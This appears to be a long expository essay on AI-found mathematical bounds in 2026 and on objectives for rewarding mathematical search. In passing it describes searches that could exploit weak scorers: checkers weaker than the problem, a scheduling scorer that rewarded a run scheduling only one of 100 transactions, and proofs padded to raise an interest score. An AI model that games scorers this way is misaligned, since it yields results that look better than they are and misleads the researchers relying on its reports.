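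## Bounds that moved an exponent or refuted a conjecture

The size of an improvement is a poor guide to the proof behind it, so another way to judge a new bound is by what it changes. Some bounds change only a decimal, like the latest ones on the first autocorrelation constant. Others change an exponent, which determines how fast a quantity grows as the problem gets larger. A few change what is known to be possible, for example by refuting a conjecture. In 2026 AI systems produced bounds of all three kinds, and the clearest case of a refuted conjecture comes from a problem about points in the plane.

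### How often can the same distance occur?

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. Points spaced 1 apart on a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n.

A grid has more pairs at distance 1 if we choose a longer distance that occurs more often, then shrink the grid until that distance is 1. Each point well inside a large integer grid has 12 others at distance 5, in the directions (±5, 0), (0, ±5), (±3, ±4) and (±4, ±3). This counts each pair twice, so a grid of n points has about 6n such pairs. The distance √1105 gives about 16n because 1105 = 5 × 13 × 17, and each distinct prime factor that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 doubles the number of directions.

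These primes get larger, so the grid has to grow quickly to fit each new one. Erdős showed that the best grids have at least n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, for some constant c. The term c/log log n shrinks to zero extremely slowly as n grows. Erdős conjectured that the extra term in the exponent shrinks to zero for every arrangement, and most experts agreed.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many n, the model's construction has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number that the original proof didn't specify. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) checked and simplified the proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, and their version gives a δ of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Even a δ this small refutes the conjecture, because it doesn't shrink to zero as n grows. Sawin (2026) then sharpened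 every step in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* and reached δ = 0.014114.

With Sawin's exponent, doubling the number of points multiplies the guaranteed number of pairs per point by 2^0.014114, a gain of about 1%. The number of pairs per point in Erdős's grids also grows, but its percentage gain per doubling falls toward zero. Sawin's fixed gain compounds, multiplying the number of pairs per point by about 2.7 over 100 doublings and by about 18,000 over 1,000.

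The new bound is better only for enormous sets. By a rough calculation, the exponent for the best grids is about 1 + 0.69/log log n (natural logarithms), which stays above 1.014 until n has roughly 10²¹ digits. A program that compared the two bounds at any number of points it could store would therefore rate the old one higher.

### Fixing the primes and changing the numbers

Erdős's grid is the set of Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. The squared distance of a + bi from zero is (a + bi)(a − bi). The prime 5 splits into (2 + i)(2 − i), and choosing between these two factors doubles the number of directions. Getting more choices in this number system requires more and larger primes.

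The new construction keeps the primes fixed and changes the number system. A number field extends the fractions by adding roots of polynomials, and its degree is the number of fractions needed to describe one of its elements. In a field of high degree, a single small prime can split into many factors, each of which gives another choice.

The construction starts with points in a lattice whose dimension grows with the degree, then projects them onto the plane. An example with invented figures shows where the fixed exponent comes from. Suppose the set at stage d has at most 1,000ᵈ points and at least 1.1ᵈ unit-distance pairs per point. Since log 1.1/log 1,000 is about 0.0138, the number of pairs per point grows at least as fast as the number of points to the power 0.0138.

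A step of length 1 in the plane could come from a very long step in the lattice, which would lead outside the set. The proof avoids this by using CM fields, in which a number with absolute value 1 in one projection has absolute value 1 in all of them. The class number, which measures how far a field is from having unique factorisation, also mustn't grow too fast with the degree, because a larger class number leaves fewer useful steps. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had already shown how to build infinite towers of suitable fields, and later number theorists had shown how to make chosen primes split in them.

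Sawin offers a reason people missed this route. The natural way to generalise the grid is to pick one new field and take more and more of its points. That gives essentially the same growth as Erdős's grid, whatever the field's degree, so the calculation gives no reason to try letting the degree increase.

### What the counterexample taught

The best upper bound is still a constant times n^(4/3), which Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter proved in 1984. The true exponent is therefore between about 1.014 and 1.333. Most experts had expected it to be exactly 1.

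Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist and one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the companion paper, at first thought the model had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it was a disproof, because he had expected a proof to need a major new idea. He suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest list of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. Here the first hint would be to look for a counterexample, a short hint but a valuable one when nearly everyone believes the conjecture. He guesses that the whole list would be fairly short, and shorter than the list for Guth and Katz's celebrated work on how few different distances n points can determine. He would still have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals.

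Thomas Bloom asked whether the result improves our understanding of discrete geometry, and answered with "a moderated yes". It shows that deep number theory is more relevant to such problems than people had suspected, but it contains no powerful new geometric tools, which a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed.

The algebraic geometer Daniel Litt called it the first result produced autonomously by an AI that he found exciting in itself. He also observed that the best such results have come from running systems through whole lists of problems, whereas people pick a few questions out of curiosity. OpenAI found this one the same way, while testing a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems.

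Sawin found serious obstacles to using the same idea on two related problems. For the number of distinct distances, a small prime p improves the count only by a factor of about 1 + 1/p, which is too little to offset what the construction loses as the fields become more complicated.

By August, OpenAI had listed five later papers that built on the result, including one by Bloom, Sawin and two others arguing that the sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers. The conjecture, also from Erdős's circle of problems, is that a finite set of numbers must produce nearly as many different sums or different products as its size allows. Work has also begun on improving the exponent. *Algorithmic exploration of the unit distance problem in the rational plane* (2026) cites a June paper on optimising explicit certificates for the lower bound, so 1.014 may no longer be the record.

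### The Grothendieck constant

Both bounds on the Grothendieck constant improved by decimals in August 2026, but one improvement used a new kind of proof, so it does not fit neatly into one category.

Suppose each row and each column of a table of numbers is given a sign, +1 or −1, and every entry is multiplied by the signs of its row and column. Finding the signs that make the sum of the results largest is hard for big tables. An easier problem replaces each sign with a unit vector and each product of signs with an inner product. This replacement cannot lower the largest sum, and the Grothendieck constant, K, is the smallest number such that it never raises that sum by more than a factor of K.

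For the table with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), the sum is at most 2 with signs. With unit vectors it reaches 2√2 when the two column vectors are perpendicular and each row vector points along the sum or difference it multiplies, so K is at least √2, about 1.414. K limits how well the easier problem can approximate the hard one, and also how far quantum correlations can exceed classical ones in certain experiments.

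Upper bounds come from rounding schemes, which turn the vectors back into signs without losing too much. Jean-Louis Krivine's 1977 scheme transforms the vectors, then gives each one a sign according to which side of a random hyperplane it falls on. It gives an upper bound of 1.78221, which Krivine conjectured was the exact value of K. In 2011 Braverman and three colleagues refuted the conjecture by proving that K is smaller, but they didn't say by how much. Naor and Regev later proved that mixtures of schemes like Krivine's can give bounds as close to K as one likes if they use enough dimensions.

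In June 2026, Heilman (2026), in *An Upper Bound on Grothendieck's Constant*, proved a bound about 10⁻⁵ below Krivine's, and Saha, Li and colleagues independently proved a similar one. Their paper *New Lower and Upper Bounds for the Grothendieck Constant* (2026) then lowered the bound to 1.78187, which is 3.47 × 10⁻⁴ below Krivine's, by letting the number of dimensions grow. In an ordinary scheme, every pair of matching coordinates has the same correlation, t. Adding up cubic functions of many such coordinates gives, in the limit, a new pair with correlation t³, so the designer has more freedom to cancel unwanted terms.

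The lower bound rose much further, from 1.67696 to 6π/11, or about 1.71360. For decades people had tried to raise it by constructing tables on which vectors do much better than signs. Two recent papers had improved it that way, but only by 10⁻²⁶ and 10⁻¹². Saha and colleagues instead proved a limit on how good any rounding scheme can be, which gives a lower bound on K by Naor and Regev's theorem.

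A scheme has a curve H(t) = b₁t + b₃t³ + …, which measures how correlated the final signs are when the inputs have correlation t. The best curves are steep and nearly straight. Saha and colleagues showed that every scheme satisfies

b₃ ≥ 2b₁ − 11/6.

For the hyperplane scheme, H(t) is arcsin t = t + t³/6 + …, and the two sides of the inequality are equal. The inequality means that a steep curve has to bend, so the performance measure in Krivine's method is at most 11/12. The lower bound on K is π/2 divided by that limit, or 6π/11. Mixing schemes averages their coefficients, so the inequality also holds for mixtures, as Naor and Regev's theorem requires.

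The two new bounds show that the first decimal digit of K is 7. The lower bound rose about 100 times as much as the upper bound fell from Krivine's value.

### Six failures and a seventh attempt

The lower bound came from an AI system that people repeatedly redirected. *Long-Horizon AI Research for Grothendieck Constant* (Li, Saha and colleagues, 2026) describes about 240 sessions between 16 June and 24 July, in which an OpenAI model developed the arguments, Anthropic's Claude Code ran the calculations, and the researchers sent around 40 directives. The researchers had found the new upper bound earlier, in conversation with GPT-5.5 Pro.

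The system first looked for a still better upper bound. It tried six approaches, which all failed for the same reason, and then started a seventh. The researchers told it to use the failures to prove a theorem about what no scheme could do. It proved such a limit in two dimensions, but then spent many sessions on special cases that didn't combine into a general result. The researchers told it to stop refining the two-dimensional case and spend several sessions on theory alone. It found the right form for the inequality in the second of those sessions.

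The system now had a family of possible inequalities and tended to pursue the strongest. The researchers asked it to finish proving any one of them, even a weak one, and the one it proved gave 6π/11.

This is some of the most direct evidence for a habit like drift. Li and colleagues report that the system sometimes chose a sharper result about a restricted case over a more general one, and that it did not reliably detect when a search had stopped being useful. But the evidence comes from a single run, and people had set the target. The first redirection contained no new mathematics, and after receiving it, the system did nearly all the technical work itself.

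The researchers have checked only some of the bounds that came out of the project.

| Bound on K | Value | Who has checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower, published in August | 1.71360 | The researchers, with computer-certified calculations |
| Upper, published in August | 1.78187 | The researchers, with computer-certified calculations |
| Lower, later in the run | 1.7311, then 1.7415 | Only the AI system |
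| Upper, later in the run | 1.781802, then 1.781332 | Only the AI system |
| Upper, session 44 | 1.780224 | Withdrawn |

The withdrawn value is a reason to be careful with the other values. It came from a quick numerical estimate that the system had marked as safe only for exploration. The warning disappeared as the system rewrote its notes, and about 40 sessions later the estimate became a record. A test exposed the mistake 25 days later.

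In September, *Heuristic lower bounds on real Grothendieck constants of finite and infinite order* (2026) still gave 6π/11 as the best rigorous lower bound. In *A computer-assisted upper bound of 1.7813 for the real Grothendieck constant*, Peng (2026) separately proved an upper bound smaller than even the system's unconfirmed one.

In the same month, *Sharper Bounds for the Complex Grothendieck Constant* (2026) improved both bounds on the complex version of the constant, which applies to tables of complex numbers. Using some ideas from the real case, it raised the lower bound from 1.33807 to 1.4 and lowered the upper bound from 1.404909 to 1.404899, closing about 93% of the gap between them.

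A large ratio can make a tiny numerical improvement sound important. In November, *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement* reported an upper bound on K "roughly 10¹⁵-fold tighter" than the one obtained by working out the constants in the 2011 proof. The new bound is only 10⁻¹⁷ below Krivine's, while the August bound is more than 10¹³ times as far below it.

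### Sphere packing in high dimensions

Some of the ten results that OpenAI announced in August changed exponents. One concerns the densest packing of equal balls when the dimension, d, is large. Upper bounds on the density have the form 2^(−αd), apart from factors that matter less as d grows, so a larger α means a stronger bound. Kabatiansky and Levenshtein proved a bound with α = 0.59906 in 1978. Cohn and Zhao later improved that bound by a constant factor, which left α unchanged.

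OpenAI's model raised α to 0.6044. This lowers the density bound by a factor of about 1.4 in 100 dimensions and about 41 in 1,000, ignoring the less important factors. The new value is exactly ½ log₂(2π/e), which five researchers had conjectured to be the strength of the linear programming bound in high dimensions.

The model also proved that no function used in the linear programming bound can give a larger α. A function that did would lead to another function whose negative part, which makes up half its total size, must lie inside a small ball around the origin. The proof shows that a ball of that size can contain almost none of such a function. Improving the exponent again will therefore require a different method.

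The known packings are still far from the upper bound. *Lattice packing of spheres in high dimensions using a stochastically evolving ellipsoid* (Klartag, 2025) proved that some packings have density at least a constant times d² × 2^(−d). The exponent in this lower bound is 1, compared with 0.6044 in the upper bound.

The model that found the argument also wrote a Lean version of it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that, according to the repository, none of the ten Lean proofs has an unproven step.

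Verifying a proof in Lean does not establish who first had the ideas in it. The mathematician Stephen Miller says that the sphere-packing proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper he wrote with a collaborator, and that OpenAI presented the argument as its own. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, he calls the company's treatment of earlier work systematic. OpenAI replied that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and planned small updates to the paper. If Miller is right, the exponent is still new, but less of the method is original.

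### A strip with no zeros

OpenAI's October release claimed that the zeta function has no zeros in a strip of fixed width just to the left of the line with real part 1. Earlier methods ruled out zeros only in regions that become narrower as one moves up the line. If every zero has real part at most 1 − δ, the standard estimate for the number of primes up to x is wrong by at most about x^(1 − δ). The narrowing regions don't give an error bound with an exponent below 1, so a fixed-width strip would lower the exponent from 1 to 1 − δ.

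The proof of the Riemann hypothesis superseded this result within seven weeks. It puts all the relevant zeros on the line with real part 1/2 and reduces the error to about √x. The strip therefore exists whether or not OpenAI's argument for it is correct. The speed surprised even Anthropic, one of the companies involved. In August it had published another of Claude's results about the zeta function and said it did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis.

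### Where the test goes wrong

The October release also claimed a new bound on the matrix-multiplication exponent ω, the smallest number for which two n × n matrices can be multiplied in about n^ω steps. The school method takes about n³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method repeatedly to blocks of a larger matrix gives an exponent of log₂ 7, or about 2.807. Since the answer has n² entries, ω is at least 2. OpenAI's claim about the zero-free strip follows from a later theorem, but its claim about ω still depends on its own proof.

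Every improvement to the bound on ω changes an exponent, but some change it only slightly. In 2014 François Le Gall proved an upper bound of 2.3728639, and in 2020 Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams lowered it to 2.3728596. Over 100 doublings of n, that reduces the bound on the number of steps by about 0.03%. Sawin's exponent makes a difference of a factor of 2.7 over the same range. So when a bound moves an exponent, the size of the change also matters.

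The test can also exclude large improvements. Klartag's packings improved on earlier ones by a factor of roughly d/log d, where d is the dimension, but the exponent stayed at 1. In 1,000 dimensions that factor is about 145, ignoring constants, far more than the factor of 41 that OpenAI's new exponent gives for the upper bound.

The test is most wrong about the lower bound on the Grothendieck constant. The new bound came from a proof about every rounding scheme, which replaced a search for hard tables that had made almost no progress in 40 years. But it changed a decimal rather than an exponent and refuted no well-known conjecture, so under the test it falls in the same category as an autocorrelation record that moved in the sixth decimal place.

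## Objectives that reward more than a better number

A search needs an objective before it starts, but mathematicians can see what a bound changed only after someone has proved it. Most record searches use the number itself as the objective. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, for example, the reward for an upper bound is proportional to 1/bound, or zero if the function breaks the problem's rules. Lowering the upper bound on the first autocorrelation constant from 1.5032 to 1.50286 raises that reward by about 0.02%, whether the new function uses a new idea or only more steps. The paper argues that small improvements matter because each may rule out a family of approaches. Some do, but the reward does not measure this.

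### Grading the problem before the search

The drift argument relies on the assumption that nobody gives sensible weights to different kinds of result. Experts can set these weights by deciding in advance how much a solution to each problem would be worth.

The most developed attempt is FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of unsolved problems that came out in full in July 2026. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, from the research organisation behind it, explains that working mathematicians proposed the problems and that Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik reviewed them as an editorial board. Each problem belongs to one of four tiers:

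- *Moderately Interesting*: the problem is at least ten years old, at least two independent teams have worked on it, and it connects to broader questions.
- *Solid Result*: a strong researcher in the area would be happy if their typical work were of this quality.
- *Major Advance*: a typical mathematician in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note and probably learn the outline of the solution.
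- *Breakthrough*: a typical mathematician in any area would want to know about it.

Every problem on Epoch AI's fixed list comes with a program that checks solutions, and for some the goal is to beat a record. Epoch AI marks such a problem as solved the first time someone beats the record. By default it doesn't count later gains, because few people will have tried to beat the new value, so a system can't earn new credit for each decimal place. The fixed list also provides what Epoch AI calls a "denominator", so readers can see how many problems a system failed to solve.

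Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that the first problem solved was a 2019 conjecture by Will Brian and Paul Larson, who had tried several times to settle it and failed. Brian had put it in the lowest tier and predicted that a solution would suit a speciality journal and probably raise new questions. He still thinks so, and plans to write up the solution. This is one accurate forecast, although Brian both made it and judged the result.

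Each grade applies to the problem, so an uninteresting solution gets the same grade as a good one. In Epoch AI's commentary from the board, Litt says people can evaluate record-breaking problems only in retrospect, because a model may just have scaled up existing ideas or computing power. He also expects that some checkers may test something weaker than the problem requires. Companies can buy access to the checkers, as OpenAI has, and anyone who can run a checker many times has a better chance of finding such a weakness.

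The need for a checker also limits what the experts can grade. Romik points out that a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis would fit the format but a proof would not. The proof that Alpöge and Claude completed in November would therefore have earned nothing.

Wang and colleagues used their own judgment to grade HorizonMath's unsolved problems by difficulty, from Level 1 (probably solvable with known techniques) to Level 3 (a major breakthrough). But any strict improvement counts as a pass when a problem asks for a better bound, so a search could pass a Level 2 problem of this kind without the new insight that level is supposed to require.

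### One program for every size

AlphaEvolve's generaliser mode rewards generality directly by averaging a program's results over many sizes n. This average is a graded score, so a search can improve it step by step. Georgiev and colleagues hoped that AlphaEvolve would find a pattern in its own solutions for small n and extend it. On some problems they gave it only the small cases, which seemed to produce more general ideas.

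This mode led to Tao's theorem on Nikodym sets. But his paper on sum-difference exponents came from constructions found in search mode, so it might not have been written if the objective had accepted only general programs.

Programs often work at only one size. In *ImprovEvolve* (2026), another system's best program for packing 11 hexagons produced overlapping hexagons when run with more than 11. ImprovEvolve's program, after some editing, gave orderly packings of 25 to 30 hexagons. All six were records because nobody had reported packings of those sizes before.

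Generality is also easy to achieve without a new idea. One can pack any number of circles in a unit square by placing as many as possible in a square grid and adding small ones in the gaps. For 26 circles, this gives 25 of radius 0.1 and one of radius 0.0414. The radii sum to 2.541, only 3.6% below the best known value of 2.636.

A program could also store a good answer for every size in the test, or run an optimiser each time. To prevent this, a description of the FrontierMath problems on the mathematics site 3Blue1Brown suggests testing the program on integers so large that a search is hopeless and nobody knows an answer.

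### Asking for an explanation with the object

An objective could also require the search to return a proof or a structural account along with its witness. Deep Think supplied the proof for AlphaEvolve's Kakeya sets. Georgiev and colleagues compared its formula for the sets' sizes with the actual sizes for several primes, and the match gave them some confidence in the proof.

A proof alone may explain nothing, because checking a witness is already a proof. For example, Lean could verify the 604-point kissing configuration by checking all 182,106 pairs of points, but this would not explain why the points fit.

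Requiring a short description would rule out a list of coordinates, but a short description can be just as uninformative. A few lines of code that run an optimiser from a fixed random seed can reproduce a packing exactly, and though far shorter than the coordinates, they explain no more. A better test would give another program only the description and have it build the next case, or prove that the object is valid without checking every pair. No published record search seems to use a score like that.

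Requiring an explanation for every result could also discard results that are explained only later. For example, the explanation for Cohn and Elkies's nearly exact sphere-packing bounds came thirteen years after the bounds themselves.

### Scoring interest directly

Lenat hand-wrote AM's rules about what was interesting. In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) used an LLM to evolve such rules instead.

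The FERMAT environment starts with a few definitions and builds new ones by fixed operations. For example, it can start from "x times z equals y", add "there is a z such that", and get "x divides y". Other operations form conjectures, which a theorem prover tries to settle. An interestingness measure is a short program that scores the concepts to guide what FERMAT builds next. An LLM rewrites this program in a loop like FunSearch's. The program's fitness is the number of known concepts and theorems that FERMAT rediscovers in a 60-second run, out of a list of 180 for number theory or 67 for a finite field with 27 elements.

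| Measure | Starting from zero and successor | Starting from arithmetic | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Best hand-written measure | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Evolved | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| Evolved, with reusable code | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

The best hand-written measure came from HR, a theory-formation program from around 2000. It scores a concept as 1 divided by the number of steps needed to build it, so it favors simple concepts and can't guide the search far beyond them. The evolved measures did much better when FERMAT started from arithmetic, where they led it to powers and primes. Saving useful code made no clear difference, since the average of 24.0 has a standard deviation of 10.5 over four runs.

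The reward counts only rediscoveries, so a measure could score well by fitting the list of known results without being useful beyond it. The evolved measures also overrated the concept "equals", which filled the theories with redundant or vacuous statements.

Difficulty is another possible measure. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) describes Minimo, a system that treats a problem as interesting when its prover can barely solve it. A long, pointless calculation could meet that standard.

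*What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) compared measures like these with mathematicians' choices. One test used Mathlib, where contributors list the main results of each file. The ratio of proof length to statement length ranked a main result above an unlisted theorem in about 69% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. A weighted combination of features that are available once a theorem is proved reached 78%, and adding an LLM's rating raised that to 81%. The weights favor long proofs of short statements, deep chains of earlier results, and proofs that draw on several subfields. A search rewarded according to these weights could raise its score by padding its proofs with detours.

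The combination was much worse at telling a theorem from its close variants. An LLM wrote dull variants of 1,467 results that mathematicians had singled out. After Gangloff removed features that gave away the answer, the combination put the real result first in 33% of groups, against 21% by chance. That small advantage didn't carry over to new types of variant. This is a serious weakness for judging records, because a new record usually has the same statement as the old one with a different number.

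LLM judges have a different bias, toward difficult problems. Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, collected ratings of contest problems from 63 people and 12 LLMs. On average, people and LLMs agreed fairly well on which problems were interesting. But the reasoning models' ratings of interest closely matched their ratings of difficulty, with a squared correlation of at least 0.9, compared with an average of 0.47 for people. A search that uses such a judge might therefore favor hard problems over good ones. These were high-school problems, however, and judgments of research may differ.

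### Beating an ordinary optimiser or passing a barrier

One could also count only the part of a gain that ordinary software would not have found. For 15 hexagons, where a lower value is better, *ImprovEvolve* reached 4.4473. The best human value was 4.4541, but the general-purpose solvers of Berthold and colleagues had reached 4.4477. The gain is 0.0068 over the human record but only 0.0004 over the solvers, so about 94% of it would not count. For 14 hexagons, ImprovEvolve's edited program only matched the solvers, so none of its gain would count.

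This test is easy to pass if the baseline is weak. Sander notes that the best solvers for packing many circles combine penalties for overlap, repeated jumps away from local optima, and linear programming to set the radii. A fair baseline would need all of these and the same expert hints as the search being tested, since Gideoni and colleagues found that knowledge supplied in the prompt can greatly affect how efficient a search appears.

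Which system performs best can also depend on how many runs the computing budget allows. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary systems forty times each on five tasks. On the Heilbronn problem, AdaEvolve had the best average score for a single run, but EvoX was ahead when each system kept the best of its forty runs.

The same experiment shows that a large margin can be meaningless. One task was to schedule 100 transactions efficiently, but the scorer did not check that all 100 were included. Two of AdaEvolve's forty runs scheduled only one. The resulting score was more than four times any earlier one, so an objective based on the margin over a baseline would have ranked this result far above every complete schedule.

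A search can aim to pass a barrier instead of a baseline, such as a value conjectured to be the best possible or a proved limit on what a known method can do. Mathematicians usually learn something when a search passes a barrier, but the barrier has to be current. AlphaEvolve passed the value once conjectured for the Hardy–Littlewood constant, but mathematicians already knew the true value.

### Waiting for other mathematicians to use it

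The most direct evidence that a result matters is that other mathematicians go on to use it, but Bloom writes in Epoch AI's commentary that a solution's importance may take years or decades to become evident. Early evidence can also be misleading. Copernicus's model of circular orbits around the Sun was less accurate than Ptolemy's older model, as Patel notes in the introduction to his interview with Tao, so judging the two by accuracy would have meant rejecting the better idea.

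The delay makes it nearly impossible to train a search directly on later use, because the search needs the score from each round to choose what to try next. If scoring took ten years, a hundred successive rounds would take a thousand years. The score would also be noisy, since a result may go unused just because few people read the paper. Agents could also inflate their scores by citing one another.

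A system could instead learn from old papers to predict which results people will use. Gangloff tried this on 4,244 papers, pairing results that later papers cited with others from the same paper. The combined features and an LLM's rating picked the cited result in 60% of pairs. Predictions based only on whether the original authors had stated a result in their introduction, and whether they called it a theorem, a lemma or something else, were right in 62.5%.

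Waiting to see how much people use a result may be less necessary for theorems than for definitions. In Mathlib, data on later use did not improve predictions of which theorems people had singled out. Later use was the best predictor of which definitions they had singled out, and the form of a new definition did not predict how much people would use it.

### Five tests on three results

Nobody seems to have applied all five tests to the same results. The table gives the likely outcome of each test for Cognizant's 27-circle packing, which improved the record in the fourth decimal place, the 604-point kissing configuration in dimension 11, and the construction that refuted Erdős's unit distance conjecture.

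| Test | 27 circles | 604 points | Unit distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert grade | Probably below the lowest tier | One of the lower tiers | One of the top two tiers |
| Works for every size | No | No | For infinitely many sizes |
| Proof or account | A check of coordinates | A partial account | A full proof with an explanation |
| Measure of interest | Low | Unclear | High |
| Optimiser or barrier | A cheap solver finds it | Beats simple baselines | Refutes a conjecture |

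All five objectives give the circle packing little credit, but they differ on the 604-point configuration. It covers only one dimension, so it fails the test of generality, though Kamenetsky soon used it to set a record in dimension 59. It easily beats the simple baselines of Gideoni and colleagues. Under Epoch AI's rule for records, it would get no credit if the listed target had been the older record of 592, because AlphaEvolve's 593 points would already have solved the problem.

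The unit-distance construction would do well on every test if people applied it, but poorly on the versions a program could run. Because it beats Erdős's grids only for enormous sets of points, a program that averaged over feasible sizes, or compared it with an ordinary optimiser, would reject it. The FrontierMath format probably couldn't have included the original problem, because no finite set of points settles it.

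The automatic versions of the other two tests also have problems. Lean would accept correct proofs of all three results but wouldn't rank them. The ratio of proof length to statement length could rank the 604 points first, because a one-line claim about them can have a proof with 182,106 separate checks.

### If people go on choosing the problems

Perhaps a search doesn't need a better objective if a person has already chosen a problem worth solving. The program can then pursue the number without assessing its importance. Mishra and colleagues observe that FunSearch and AlphaEvolve depended on people to set targets or design heuristics. The unit-distance result came from a list of Erdős's problems, so the model did not need to judge whether the question was interesting.

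This reply works only if people can supply good problems as fast as programs use them up. HorizonMath has 113 problems, while OpenAI's October release came from attempts at about 4,000, about 35 times as many. Litt says interesting questions take a lot of effort to generate, and Epoch AI says that paying mathematicians is its main cost. The supply could even shrink, since Tao warns that mathematicians may stop sharing research directions.

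On the other hand, solving a problem often creates new ones, as Brian expected his would. Bloom adds that there is always a more difficult variant. But if the new problem is only the next dimension or the next decimal place, it adds to the number of targets for a search without improving their quality.

Programs have begun to write problems too. In *MECA* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), some agents develop a conjecture and a mechanism that might explain it, while others assess the conjecture's validity and research value. The resulting problems were challenging for automated provers, but that does not show they were worth solving.

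*Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (2026) uses AI referees to decide whether a strong researcher should spend substantial time on a conjecture. Each referee has a budget of $3.50 and 60 steps, and must look for signs that the conjecture is false, already known, easy, or a routine variation. If the referees' verdicts determine which problems a search receives, a program is judging significance before the search begins.
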